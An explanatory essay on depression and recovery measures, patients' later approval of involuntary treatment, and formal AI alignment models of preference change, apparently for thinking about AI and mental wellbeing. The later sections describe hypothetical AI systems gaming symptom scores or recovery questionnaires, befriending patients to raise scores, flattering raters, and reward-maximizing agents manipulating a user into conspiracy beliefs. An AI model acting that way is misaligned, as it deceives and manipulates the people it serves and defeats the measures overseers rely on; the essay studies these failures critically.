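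The extreme case is a man whose pleasure electrode keeps him in bliss all day, and who sleeps and eats normally but does nothing else. On the Hamilton depression scale, he might get all 4 points for neglecting work and interests and no points on any other item. Psychiatrists usually count a score of 7 or less as remission, meaning that the depression has lifted, so his score would qualify.

Doctors who adjust treatment to reach a target symptom score face a milder version of the problem. In *Why Do Some Depressed Outpatients Who Are in Remission ... Not Consider Themselves to Be in Remission?*, Zimmerman, Martinez and colleagues (2012) describe a trial in which doctors raised the dose after four weeks, and again two weeks later, if a patient's score was still above 5. Patients in the remission range stayed on the same dose. The researchers reject using the score alone to decide whether to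 raise a dose or keep it the same. For example, someone with hardly any symptoms may still need help with a failing marriage.

Aiming for a threshold on a symptom scale is safer than aiming for the greatest possible improvement, because a doctor who has reached the threshold stops trying to lower the score. A threshold doesn't help if the score is low for the wrong reason, as it is for the man with the electrode.

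### What patients mean by remission

In *How Should Remission From Depression Be Defined?*, Zimmerman and colleagues (2006), from the same research group at Rhode Island Hospital, had 535 outpatients rate the importance of 16 possible signs that a depression was over. The signs that patients most often called very important were positive mental health, such as optimism and self-confidence, feeling like their usual self, and returning to their usual level of functioning. The absence of symptoms came close behind. Patients didn't have to choose between the signs, and on average they called 10.7 of the 16 very important.

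In the 2012 study, 63 of the 140 patients who scored 7 or less on the Hamilton scale did not think they were in remission. More than half of these 63 had at least moderate difficulty in some area of life, such as work or friendships, compared with a fifth of the patients who thought they were in remission. The 63 also had more symptoms, so a stricter cutoff would remove part of the disagreement. Conversely, about a quarter of patients above the cutoff thought they were in remission, according to CME Outfitters' *Some Depressed Outpatients Who Are Not Assessed to be in Remission*.

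Clinicians and patients may also want different things from treatment. *Patients' and clinicians' perspectives on relevant treatment outcomes in depression* (2020) reports interviews with seven clinicians and group discussions with 11 patients. All the clinicians stressed reducing symptoms, but this was not an obvious theme among the patients. Both groups wanted patients to regain their relationships and reach their own goals.

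### Personal recovery

People with long-term mental illness had already argued that they could live well without being cured. In 1993 the American psychologist William Anthony defined recovery as, among other things, "a way of living a satisfying, hopeful, and contributing life" despite the limits caused by illness. *A systematic review of measures of the personal recovery orientation* quotes this definition and contrasts personal recovery with clinical recovery, in which the illness goes away.

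In 2011 Mary Leamy and her colleagues reviewed the literature on recovery and found five processes, whose initials spell CHIME: connectedness, hope, identity, meaning and empowerment. *‘I’m proud of how far I’ve come. I’m just ready to work’*, a study of Australian employment services, explains each of them. Omar is an invented example of how they might look in one life. He has schizophrenia and hears a voice most evenings, even on medication.

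- Connectedness: he eats with his sister on Sundays and belongs to a group of people who hear voices.
- Hope: he expects to be living in his own apartment within two years.
- Identity: he introduces himself as a bicycle mechanic.
- Meaning: he teaches teenagers to fix their own bikes.
- Empowerment: he and his psychiatrist agreed on a lower dose, because the higher one made his hands shake.

A scale that counted only symptoms would record the voice and miss everything else on this list. The framework also leaves out some of what people want. *In Pursuit of Recovery* asked patients with psychosis, their carers and professionals what mattered most, and 13 percent of the answers fit none of the five processes. Patients often named things like balance, relaxation and physical fitness.

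Researchers disagree about how closely personal recovery follows symptoms. *Associations between personal recovery and service user-rated versus clinician-rated clinical recovery* cites some studies that found no relationship and others that found a significant one. *The roles of stress, illness management, and goal setting on the association* (2025) reports that the two are often related, but that many people whose symptoms have gone still function poorly. In *Longitudinal changes in personal recovery in individuals with psychotic disorders through hospitalisation*, patients' symptoms improved significantly in hospital, but their average recovery scores did not change. This would be expected if recovery depends on things a hospital ward can't supply, such as a job and friends.

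### Trials of recovery-oriented care

The main British attempt to raise personal recovery directly was REFOCUS, a program that trained mental health teams for a year. Staff learned coaching skills and how to support goals that patients set themselves. Slade, Bird and colleagues (2011) predicted in *REFOCUS Trial* that patients of the trained teams would gain more on a recovery questionnaire than patients receiving ordinary care.

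In one trial, training mental health teams to support recovery made little difference to patients' scores on a recovery questionnaire. The trial assigned 14 teams to the training and 13 to ordinary care, and *Recovery-oriented mental health training interventions* reports that it included 403 patients, all with psychosis. *A Systematic Review of the Characteristics and Efficacy of Recovery Training* reports a difference of 0.63 points on the questionnaire after a year. Scores at the start had a standard deviation of almost 10, so the effect size was under 0.1. The true gain could have been as large as 2.7 points, which would still be small.

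An Australian version, REFOCUS-PULSAR, did better, with a statistically significant gain of 3.7 points. A third trial found no effect after 10 or 20 months. *The effect of Soteria on personal recovery in early episode psychosis* (2026) found small benefits from Soteria, a homelike alternative to a psychiatric ward, but the study was small and not randomized. So personal recovery may be a good description of what patients want, but nobody has reliably shown how services can produce it.

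### Why researchers keep the scales

*The PULSAR Specialist Care protocol* notes that staff in REFOCUS rated patients' functioning as improved, though patients' own recovery scores barely changed. The staff may have noticed something the questionnaire missed, or they may have seen improvement because they had just spent a year learning to promote it. Robert Heath's early claims of success, which his colleagues doubted, show what can happen when a doctor judges his own treatment. A scale with fixed questions reduces the influence of a rater's hopes, especially if the rater doesn't know who received the treatment.

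Scales also let researchers compare treatments. The 2006 study cites a review of 78 depression studies that used 28 terms for treatment outcomes, or 64 counting variations such as "partial". In 1988 a conference agreed on common definitions, including the Hamilton cutoff of 7. Patients who reach remission on a scale are less likely to relapse, so the cutoff helps predict how they will do later.

Personal recovery is vaguer, which can hurt patients. If people can live well with symptoms, a health service short of money can discharge Omar as "in recovery", though he copes partly because of the support he is about to lose. Services can also adopt the language of recovery without paying for the help. *Reviewing the evidence base for social recovery in mental health service provision* mentions a lack of resources as one reason services apply the ideas unevenly.

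An AI could game a recovery questionnaire too. Hope, confidence and a sense of control all rise in hypomania, so a drug that caused mild hypomania would probably raise the score. A chatbot could increase connectedness by becoming Omar's best friend, and he might then stop visiting his sister on Sundays.

### Several measures, or the person's own

Adding several scales into one total doesn't help much, because the AI will raise the total through whichever scale is easiest to raise. Requiring that no measure get worse is stricter. In Recourt and colleagues' trial, clinicians rated patients on seltorexant as more improved than the others, but patients' own ratings did not differ between the groups. Disagreement like this is a reason to look closer, and an average would hide it.

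The measures also need different weaknesses. The Hamilton scale, the PHQ-9 and recovery questionnaires all depend largely on what people say while they are in the state the AI has produced, so an electrode could improve all three at once. The number of mornings Omar works and his sister's opinion are harder to change by acting on his feelings. Engineers could also keep some measures out of the AI's goal and use them only as checks. But if they keep discarding versions of the AI until one passes, they are slowly optimizing for the checks.

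Goals that people set for themselves are harder to cheat on. Before treatment, Omar might write down that he wants to work four mornings a week by June and to cook for his sister once a month. Making him feel blissful wouldn't achieve either goal. Researchers could compare treatments by the share of goals that people reach, though some people set easier goals than others. An AI aiming for a high success rate could also talk Omar into wanting less. A partial safeguard is to let him revise his goals whenever he likes but give the AI no credit when he reaches a goal that it suggested lowering.

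A strict version of the rule against optimizing scores would fail the two-sided test. It would stop an AI from adjusting a dose to reach remission, as doctors do, and perhaps even from recommending the drugs that did best in trials, since researchers ranked them by scores. A looser version would let the AI use scores as evidence of how someone is doing, but not as a target. Even this version would not forbid an electrode for a healthy adult who asked for one, because an AI can grant a request without maximizing anything.

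An inspector could tell whether an AI is using a score as evidence or trying to lower it by looking at cases where the score and other evidence disagree. Suppose a woman's PHQ-9 score falls from 18 to 3, but her brother mentions that she has stopped opening her mail. An AI that uses the score as evidence would ask her about the mail, while one that is trying to lower the score would have no reason to.

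## What it shows when patients later approve of their treatment

The woman who stopped opening her mail might tell the AI that she had never felt better and was grateful for its help. The ninth candidate rule says the AI may act on someone's mind only if that person will approve of it, so her gratitude would justify the treatment. The rule is attractive because it lets the person treated make the final judgment, instead of basing it on a diagnostic manual or a symptom score.

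A rule that allows an intervention if the person will later approve of it could allow wireheading. If the current makes everything seem wonderful, the decision to implant the wire will seem wonderful too, so an AI that could foresee this would be allowed to go ahead. Psychiatrists have long defended treating people against their will on the grounds that the patients will later approve, and researchers have gone back to those patients to ask what they think.

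### The thank-you theory

The American psychiatrist Alan Stone set out what he called the thank-you theory in his 1975 book *Mental Health and Law*. Peele's 1976 review, which has the same title, explains that under the theory, the question is whether a former patient, once rational again, would thank the doctors for confining and treating them. Stone preferred this question to asking whether someone was dangerous, because he doubted that psychiatrists could predict danger to others.

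Stone attached conditions, which another reviewer, the psychiatrist and lawyer Jonas Robitscher, lists as a serious and reliably diagnosed illness, a refusal that the patient is not competent to make, and a reasonable expectation of treatment in a decent institution. Stone's test was whether a reasonable person with that illness would give up some freedom for the results that such treatment usually brings. An imagined reasonable person can't be persuaded or drugged into agreeing, so this test is much safer than relying on the patient's own thanks. But it applies only to seriously ill people, so an AI using it would again have to decide who is ill.

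*The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* (2026) describes how American states narrowed their grounds for involuntary treatment over several decades and are now widening them again.

### How many patients come round

Gardner, Lidz and colleagues interviewed 433 people within two days of their admission to psychiatric hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia for *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999). About a month after discharge, they interviewed 270 of them again. Of the 64 who had said at admission that they didn't need to be in the hospital, 33 now said they had needed to be. Only 9 of the 198 who had agreed with the admission changed their minds the other way.

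This is weaker support for Stone than it looks, because many of the 64 had entered hospital voluntarily. Of those admitted against their will, 61 percent still thought they hadn't needed to be in hospital. The patients who changed their minds weren't noticeably grateful either. Patients' ratings of how much others had coerced them, and how fairly, hadn't changed. Gardner and colleagues quote the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who argues that later approval doesn't cancel an earlier refusal and only suggests that doctors were right not to give the refusal too much weight.

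In the largest study of involuntary patients, *Patients’ views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months* (2010), Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues recruited 2,326 people in 11 European countries and asked them to rate their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). The table counts ratings above 5 as approval and includes results from England after a year.

| Patients | When researchers asked | Thought the admission right or necessary |
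|---|---|---|
| 64 Americans who had denied needing hospital | About a month after discharge | 52% |
| 1,809 involuntary patients in 11 countries | One month after admission | 55% |
| 1,613 involuntary patients in 11 countries | Three months after admission | 63% |
| 396 involuntary patients in England | One year after admission | 40% |

Fewer English patients approved from the start, with 45 percent approving after one month and 50 percent after three, so the lower figure after a year is only partly due to patients changing their minds. In Ireland, though, the share of involuntary patients who called their admission necessary also fell over a year, from 72 to 60 percent.

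Approval after three months ranged from 46 percent in one country to 86 percent in another. Patients tended to be more satisfied in countries whose laws better protected their interests, though Priebe and colleagues call this link speculative, and people in some countries may give higher ratings in general. Patients who disapprove often have specific complaints. Those Katsakou and her colleagues interviewed thought something less coercive would have worked, and saw the admission as a lasting threat to their independence.

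Patients who drop out of such studies could change the result. Priebe and colleagues lost 713 patients by the third month. If all of them disapproved, the true approval rate was 44 percent, and if all of them approved, it was 74 percent. That range also leaves out the half of eligible patients who never gave a first interview. Beck and Golowka (1988) ran an early test of Stone's theory in *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's “thank you” theory*. They reached only 60 of 104 patients at discharge, and patients who had done well were more likely to be reached. An AI that learned only from the people who kept using it would similarly miss the views of those who stopped.

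It also matters whether patients have regained the ability to make treatment decisions. Researchers at a London psychiatric hospital followed patients who lacked this ability when they arrived. A month later, 29 of the 35 who had regained it said that the doctors had made the right decisions for them, compared with 20 of the 49 who had not regained it and could answer. This is the best evidence for the thank-you theory, but it is a little circular. The test of ability includes whether patients appreciate that they are ill, so those who still deny that anything was wrong are less likely to pass.

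### Anorexia and electroconvulsive therapy

People with anorexia nervosa starve themselves, and many value their thinness and don't want to lose the illness. They are a good test of endorsement because both the illness and the treatment change what they want. In *Perceived Coercion and Change in Perceived Need for Admission*, Guarda and colleagues (2007) studied 139 inpatients with eating disorders in Baltimore. At admission, 46 denied needing to be in hospital. Two weeks later, 20 of them had changed their minds (17 of the 30 adults and 3 of the 16 minors). The adults were all formally voluntary patients. *Eating Disorders and Coercion*, an editorial in the same issue, describes such patients as offering "a grudging or overt" thank-you. "Grudging" seems closer, since patients felt as coerced after two weeks as they had at the start.

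Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010), in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, interviewed 29 young women in England who had anorexia or had recently had it. All accepted compulsion to save a life, and many were grateful for it in hindsight. One was horrified to think that doctors might have let her starve because she had said no. Most didn't think compulsion could bring about recovery once the danger had passed. Only two had received formal compulsory treatment, though about half described losing their freedom to choose. How they felt about this depended more on whether they trusted the people treating them than on how much choice they had.

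Patients who have been treated by force many more times are less forgiving. For *Living and leaving a life of coercion* (2023), Mac Donald, Gustafsson and colleagues interviewed seven Danish women who had each been treated involuntarily between five and more than a hundred times, for example by tube feeding or physical restraint. The women agreed that such treatment was occasionally necessary, and some found that tube feeding relieved them of an exhausting argument with themselves about eating. They also described the treatment as an assault, and for some the effects lasted long after they left hospital. In *Cultivating Thoughtfulness in Involuntary Care*, the psychiatrist Dinah Miller suggests that clinicians would be slower to use force if they expected it to lead to years of distress rather than eventual thanks.

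Electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) treats severe depression by passing a current through the brain of an anesthetized patient to cause a seizure. It often works when drugs have failed, but it can erase memories, so some patients are judging a period they can't fully recall. Stone wanted a court hearing before doctors gave ECT to anyone who protested. In 2003, Diana Rose and her colleagues reviewed surveys of ECT patients and found that satisfaction tended to be higher in surveys run by doctors than in those that patients ran or helped run. Patients may tell the person who treated them what that person wants to hear, which is a reason not to let an AI collect the verdicts on its own work.

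### When approval is evidence

Approval tells an AI something only if the person would probably have disapproved of a bad treatment:

strength of the evidence = (chance of approval if the treatment was good for the person) / (chance of approval if it was bad for them)

Suppose that 80 percent of the patients helped by a treatment later approve of it, as do 20 percent of those harmed by it. If the treatment was as likely to harm as to help, a patient's approval raises the chance that it helped them from 50 to 80 percent. With the pleasure electrode at full strength, nearly everyone approves whether or not it is good for them, so approval leaves the chance at about 50 percent.

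Gardner and colleagues checked whether hospital patients approved of their treatment only because it had improved their mood. If so, the patients should have come to view everything about the admission more favorably, but only their belief about whether they had needed it changed. A patient who says "I needed it, and they treated me badly" can still find fault. An AI could run the same check by asking separately about several parts of a treatment, including some that went badly, and it should be suspicious if a patient praises all of them.

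Wishful thinking is harder to detect than an artificially good mood. A patient who has lost three months to a hospital stay has a motive to believe it was worth it, but one who fought the staff every day may find it humiliating to admit that they were right. Nobody knows which bias is stronger, and both may be strongest in people whose mood is normal.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

Even sincere, clear-headed approval can fail to show that a decision was right. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman examines an ordinary way of making decisions, such as reasoning that she should work on her paper tonight instead of going to a movie because she'll be glad tomorrow that she did. She sets aside cases where the later gladness would be unreasonable, such as a drug that makes people choose terribly and feel delighted with their choices. The electrode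 is such a case if it works by warping judgment.

Her main example is a fourteen-year-old who wonders whether to have a baby. If she does, she'll love the child and be glad that he exists, and this will be entirely reasonable. It still doesn't follow that she should conceive now. If she waits until her twenties, she'll have a different child, love that one and be glad that she waited. She would be glad after either choice, so she can't use that gladness to decide between them.

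The reasoning depends on a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, if you can expect to reasonably prefer something later, when you will be no worse placed to judge, you should prefer it now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth and the truth stays the same. But what it is reasonable to prefer changes when the people we love change, or when our own characters do. The girl's later preference rests on her love for her son, and at fourteen she doesn't yet love him. Harman also discusses parents deciding whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant. That example is more controversial because Harman assumes it is better to hear, but the girl's case is enough to refute the principle.

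The argument applies to treatments that change a person's character. Harman imagines joining the Army Reserves, becoming tough and respectful of authority, and coming to value both traits, though she currently likes her habit of challenging authority. An AI could use training or drugs to change someone in the same way, and that person would later strongly approve. A natural fix is to ask how the person would feel in every future open to them, including one without the treatment. If they would be equally content in each, their approval gives the AI no reason to choose the future the AI prefers.

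Asking others who have had a treatment doesn't avoid the difficulty. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman, 2015) discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses on whether to have children, because they are glad their own exist.

The reasoning works in the paper and movie examples because tomorrow's gladness is a sign of which choice is better by standards Harman already holds. Ruth's approval of her therapy is similar, since she already wanted to sing with other people and see her grandson.

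### Requests made with the stimulator on

Denys's patient approved of her treatment while it was acting on her, and asked him to leave the stimulator at the setting that made her happy. Schermer considers whether Denys had to respect the request. The woman apparently understood her situation and could weigh it, so on many accounts she was competent to decide. The harder worry is that the stimulation may have produced her preference as well as her mood.

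Schermer, drawing on DeGrazia, Bublitz and Merkel, answers that a change in a patient's outlook is her own if she knows how it came about, nobody forced or secretly manipulated her into it, and she approves of it afterward. Schermer would find it reassuring if the patient also approved beforehand, or with the stimulator off, but doesn't require it. Schermer notes that a book by Merkel and others takes the opposite view, that only approval before the change counts.

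Each view has an awkward result. If later approval is enough, an informed wirehead who praises the current while it runs has made the preference for it her own. If only earlier approval counts, someone who agreed to a treatment is bound by a judgment she made before experiencing it. The woman with the thalamic electrode agreed to it for her pain and could not have known what else it would do to her. Asking for approval before and after treatment would catch both mistakes.

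Schermer adds that a doctor isn't obliged to grant even a competent patient's request, because respect for autonomy mainly protects people from treatment they don't want. Likewise, a person's endorsement may remove one objection to a treatment without giving an AI a reason to go ahead with it.

### Six conditions on endorsement

Approval is more convincing when it meets several conditions that a treatment can't easily satisfy by making someone feel good:

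- Consent beforehand: the person agreed to the treatment after hearing what it might do to them.
- Approval without the effect: they still approve when the drug has worn off or the current has stopped.
- Knowledge of the cause: they know what produced the change.
- Stability: they give much the same answer months later.
- Room to disapprove: they are able to notice that the treatment was bad for them, say so, and stop it without being punished.
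- Agreement from others: people who know them well also think that it did them good.

The table applies these conditions to three accepted treatments and to an electrode that a healthy adult has asked for.

| Condition | SSRI | CBT | Compulsory treatment | Electrode at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent beforehand | Usually | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approval without the effect | Sometimes | Nobody can test it | Seldom testable | Doubtful |
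| Knowledge of the cause | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Stability | Varies | Probably | Often not | Doubtful |
| Room to disapprove | Usually | Yes | Little in hospital | No |
| Agreement from others | Usually | Usually | Often | Unlikely |

The electrode meets the consent condition. Compulsory treatment could meet it only if the patient had signed a self-binding directive while well. SSRI patients usually agree to the drug, but many did so after hearing the unproven story about a serotonin shortage, and some had no warning that the drug might weaken their feelings.

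It is reasonable to ask patients whether they approve of a pill once its effects have worn off. The woman who found that she had "skated over" her life on citalopram revised her opinion only after stopping. But withdrawal symptoms or returning depression can also distort the answer. After switching off an electrode, the AI would have to wait until any craving had passed before asking, because a person who misses the current will praise it. CBT can't be switched off. Nadia has learned to question her gloomy thoughts, and nobody can restore her old habits for a week so that she can compare.

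Knowledge of the cause has to mean knowing that a treatment produced the change, since nobody fully understands how SSRIs or lithium work. The woman in Heath's film didn't know even this at first, because she thought she must be laughing at something. Someone whose opinions a chatbot gradually shifted over a year of friendly conversation could also lack this knowledge, even though the chatbot used only words.

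Many psychiatric patients change their minds about treatment, so a change of mind can't be enough to forbid it. But a single approval a few weeks after discharge is weak evidence, and an AI should ask again after a year.

The condition the electrode most clearly fails is room to disapprove. Someone whose happiness is fixed at 10 out of 10 can't feel that anything is wrong, and even if she noticed a loss, it wouldn't trouble her. Detained patients lack this room for a different reason. They may feel and think freely but praise their care to get out sooner, so their answers after discharge are better evidence of whether they approve.

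Relatives can notice what a patient doesn't, as the husband of the woman on citalopram did, but they and others around the patient also have their own interests. A principal who liked it when Nadia agreed to every extra duty might think therapy had made her worse, and most of the people around B-19 would probably have welcomed his conversion. If such people disagree with the patient, the AI has a reason to look again, but their disagreement alone shouldn't override the patient's judgment.

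An AI that insisted on all six conditions would have to refuse CBT, or at least could never confirm that CBT was allowed, and it would leave a starving woman unfed. It could reasonably insist on knowledge of the cause and room to disapprove whenever someone's mind would be permanently changed. It should also require consent, unless the person can't give it and the danger is grave. A patient who lacks room to disapprove in an emergency should get it back as soon as possible. The other three conditions work better as checks than as requirements.

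This combination forbids the electrode at full strength, even for an adult who begs for it, but it can allow a mild constant current. Imagine a healthy woman who asks for one after hearing the objections. She still has good days and bad days, and her friends find her good company. She switches the current off for a month every year, and each time she decides to turn it back on. Her approval meets all six conditions. The only remaining objection is that her good mood is not about anything in her life, and she has already considered that and doesn't mind.

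## Formal rules against influencing people and what they forbid

A patient may judge a treatment differently before and after having it, so a rule based on approval has to specify which judgment counts. Some AI researchers have tried to settle this mathematically by defining a goal that accounts for the AI's ability to change what people want. Engineers could then calculate which actions the goal permits. The simplest such rule forbids all influence, meaning any difference the AI makes to what a person believes, feels or wants, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing.

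### Wants that the AI can change

Engineers usually give an AI its goal as a reward function, which scores each action, and the AI looks for the course of action with the highest total score. The scores should reflect what some person wants, and the standard method treats those wants as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which the AI's actions can change what the person wants. At each step the person has a state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own scores. We can call these states selves.

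In the main example, an AI interacts with a man called Bob. At each step, it can either show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary self.

| Who is scoring | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI plans three steps ahead and maximizes real-time reward, which adds up Bob's score for each step as he gives it at the time. Bob starts as his ordinary self:

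doing nothing: 10 + 10 + 10 = 30

showing conspiracy theories: −100 + 100 + 100 = 100

Ordinary Bob hates the first step, but once he is a conspiracy theorist he rates the other two highly, so the AI converts him. An AI that planned only two steps ahead would leave him alone, because it would score 20 in total for doing nothing and 0 for converting him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two selves and a permanent change. If the changed self can be more satisfied in the long run than the original self ever could, an AI that maximizes real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will make the change.

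Another example resembles wireheading. One of the AI's actions makes the person score everything 20 points higher at the next step, as a mild electric current might. Yet the person's selves before and after this change would both rather the AI did nothing.

| Who is scoring | AI does nothing | AI runs the current |
|---|---|---|
| Person without the current's effect | 5 | 0 |
| Person under its effect | 25 | 20 |

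Over three steps, doing nothing scores 15 points. Running the current twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the AI runs it, although neither self wants it to. A hedonist could reply that the person feels better, which is what matters. But the calculation assumes that 20 points from one self are worth the same as 20 from another, and philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons make sense.

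### The same numbers for a tired woman and a depressed man

Carroll and colleagues then apply the same numbers to another case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised and feels energized, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would say the trainer should nudge her, though she may have good reason to want some peace.

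Psychotherapy can have the same structure as Bob's case. Walter, an invented patient, is severely depressed and stays in bed. His therapist uses behavioral activation and phones each morning to remind him of the walk they planned. While he is staying in bed, Walter rates a morning with a call −100 and a morning without one 10. After a walk he feels better, and he rates a morning with a call 100 and a morning without one −100. If the calls stop, he goes back to bed. His ratings total 100 over three mornings with calls and 30 over three mornings without them, the same as Bob's.

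Any formula that uses only these numbers must treat Bob, Diana and Walter alike, so no such formula can get Walter out of bed without also turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has a right answer, the mathematics alone may not be enough to find it.

One objection is that the numbers leave out important facts, such as whether the conspiracy theories are false and whether Walter agreed to the calls. The researchers accept that a complete description might solve the problem, but they doubt engineers could ever collect one. In practice, engineers would learn the scores by asking people or watching them, and the results would reflect moods, habits and mistakes as well as lasting values.

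Another objection is that if ordinary Bob really minds, his score should be −1,000, which would protect him for longer. But conspiracy theorist Bob could then raise his own score, and the two could go on choosing more extreme scores forever.

The same ambiguity arises with real people. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that some participants based their moral choices on fewer of the available facts in later sessions. Engineers would need to know why, because an AI should ignore the change if these participants had stopped thinking carefully, but follow their later choices if they had worked out what mattered to them.

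### Eight goals for the AI

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals that differ in which self scores each step. The table shows the result of each goal for Bob, starting from his ordinary self. The results for Walter are the same.

| Goal | Whose scores count | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self he is at each step | Converts him |
| Final reward | The self he ends up as | Converts him |
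| Initial reward | The self he starts as | Leaves him alone |
| Natural shifts | The selves he would have been without the AI | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self he is at each step, but the AI may not change how his selves develop | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | His present self, one step ahead | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | One self that the engineers choose | Depends on their choice |
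| Unambiguous desirability | Every self he could become | Leaves him alone |

Final reward gives the AI the most freedom to manipulate. The AI gains by converting Bob even in a single step, because Bob gives the score after he has been converted. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the common practice of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward flattery.

Initial reward protects Bob if he starts out ordinary, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, it keeps him that way. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns what its user, Charlie, likes and then trains to satisfy those tastes over long conversations. If Charlie initially approves of his unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. *AI Value Alignment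 for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds a similar flaw in assistants that take a user's current preferences as their target.

The initial reward rule doesn't even prevent influence. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable.

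Myopic reward reduces manipulation by stopping the AI from planning ahead, but this also rules out useful treatments. Exposure therapy is unpleasant before it helps, so an AI that looked only one step ahead would reassure the man who fears dogs and never suggest that he meet one. Myopic reward can also still encourage manipulation that gets immediate results. Clickbait gets a click right away and makes people distrust a website only later, and YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid this.

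Privileged reward requires someone to choose which self's preferences count. A popular choice is the self a person would be if better informed and more thoughtful, as in Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should follow what people would want "if they knew more" and thought faster. This might resolve Bob's case, since his new beliefs are presumably false. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that it doesn't settle cases in which people's informed preferences themselves change.

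### A ban on influence

Under constrained real-time reward, the strict no-influence rule, the AI may please Walter in any way that leaves his state of mind developing exactly as it would have without the AI. It could play music he likes, but only if the music didn't lift his depression. If he would have become suicidal without the AI, the AI would have to let that happen. So the rule forbids every effective treatment as well as the pleasure electrode.

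The natural shifts rule is a little looser because it scores each day by what Walter would have wanted that day without help. If his depression would have lifted by itself in June, the rule allows the AI to start phoning in June.

Someone also has to define inaction, which Carroll and colleagues admit is hard. In their news feed model, they treat showing ordinary news as inaction and call that choice somewhat arbitrary. If a patient had talked to an AI every evening for a year and it suddenly stopped responding, that would influence the patient a lot. Ordinary conversation may break the rule too. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's value priorities toward personal concerns.

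### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues designed the last goal in the table to allow some influence. A plan is unambiguously desirable if every self that the person could become scores it at least as high as inaction. From these plans, the AI chooses one that can't be replaced with another that raises one self's score without lowering another's.

Consider a single phone call to Walter on the third morning. Each self scores all three mornings:

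| Who is scoring | No calls | One call |
|---|---|---|
| Walter in bed | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 10 + 10 − 100 = −80 |
| Walter after a walk | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | −100 − 100 + 100 = −100 |

The call is a great improvement for the Walter who has been for a walk, but the Walter in bed scores it 110 points lower than no call, so the rule forbids it. Calls on all three mornings would total −300 for the Walter in bed and 300 for the Walter who has been for a walk. No plan that includes a call satisfies the rule, so the AI does nothing.

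The rule does allow some help. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor thinks staying undecided is the worst outcome and would still think so as a cook or as a teacher, so the AI may encourage either career. Many people who seek therapy are in a similar position. The man who fears dogs, for example, wants treatment now and would be glad of it afterward.

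But every self he could become has a veto, including the one halfway through treatment who has a spaniel beside him and wishes he had never started. Selves that would exist only if the AI acted differently also have a veto. If the AI could convince him that therapy is worthless, the objection of that convinced self counts even if the AI never tries to persuade him. An AI with more power over minds therefore faces more objectors and may do less. This could usefully restrain a manipulative AI, but it would also stop a capable therapist.

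The veto forbids giving the electrode to anyone who objects now. The healthy woman who asks for a mild current could have it only if none of her possible selves objected.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept caution that often amounts to inaction or judge which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another without a theory of whose wishes count.

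### Who steers the change

The scores also leave out what people think of the change itself. Walter might hate the calls and still want to become someone who gets up in the morning, while ordinary Bob has no such wish. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues recommend studying such preferences about preferences, which resemble Frankfurt's second-order desires, in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022). Carroll and colleagues agree that including them might help show which influence is legitimate.

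The AI researcher Nora Ammann judges changes in people's values by how they come about. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that an AI must neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent them from changing legitimately. In the post series *The Value Change Problem*, she suggests that a change is legitimate to the extent that people determine it for themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it.

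In one of her examples, a man falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to jazz until he loves it. In another, a woman comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that reveres it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Both end up loving jazz, but only the man's change seems legitimate. In an intermediate case, a website's recommendations fill someone's days with jazz videos until they are obsessed.

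This test can separate Walter from Bob because it uses facts that the scores omit. Walter agreed to the calls, and he can ignore the phone or tell his therapist to stop. Bob asked for nothing, and the AI chose what he would see. Most talking treatments pass, since patients can argue or leave. SSRIs usually pass too, though withdrawal can make stopping hard. Psilocybin is less clear. A patient can decide beforehand whether to take the capsule, but nobody can stop the session an hour later.

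The electrode at full strength fails even if the person chose it, because it leaves them unable to disapprove. The healthy woman who turns off her mild current for a month each year passes.

*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) also holds that a desirable goal doesn't excuse influence that bypasses reasoning or consent. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

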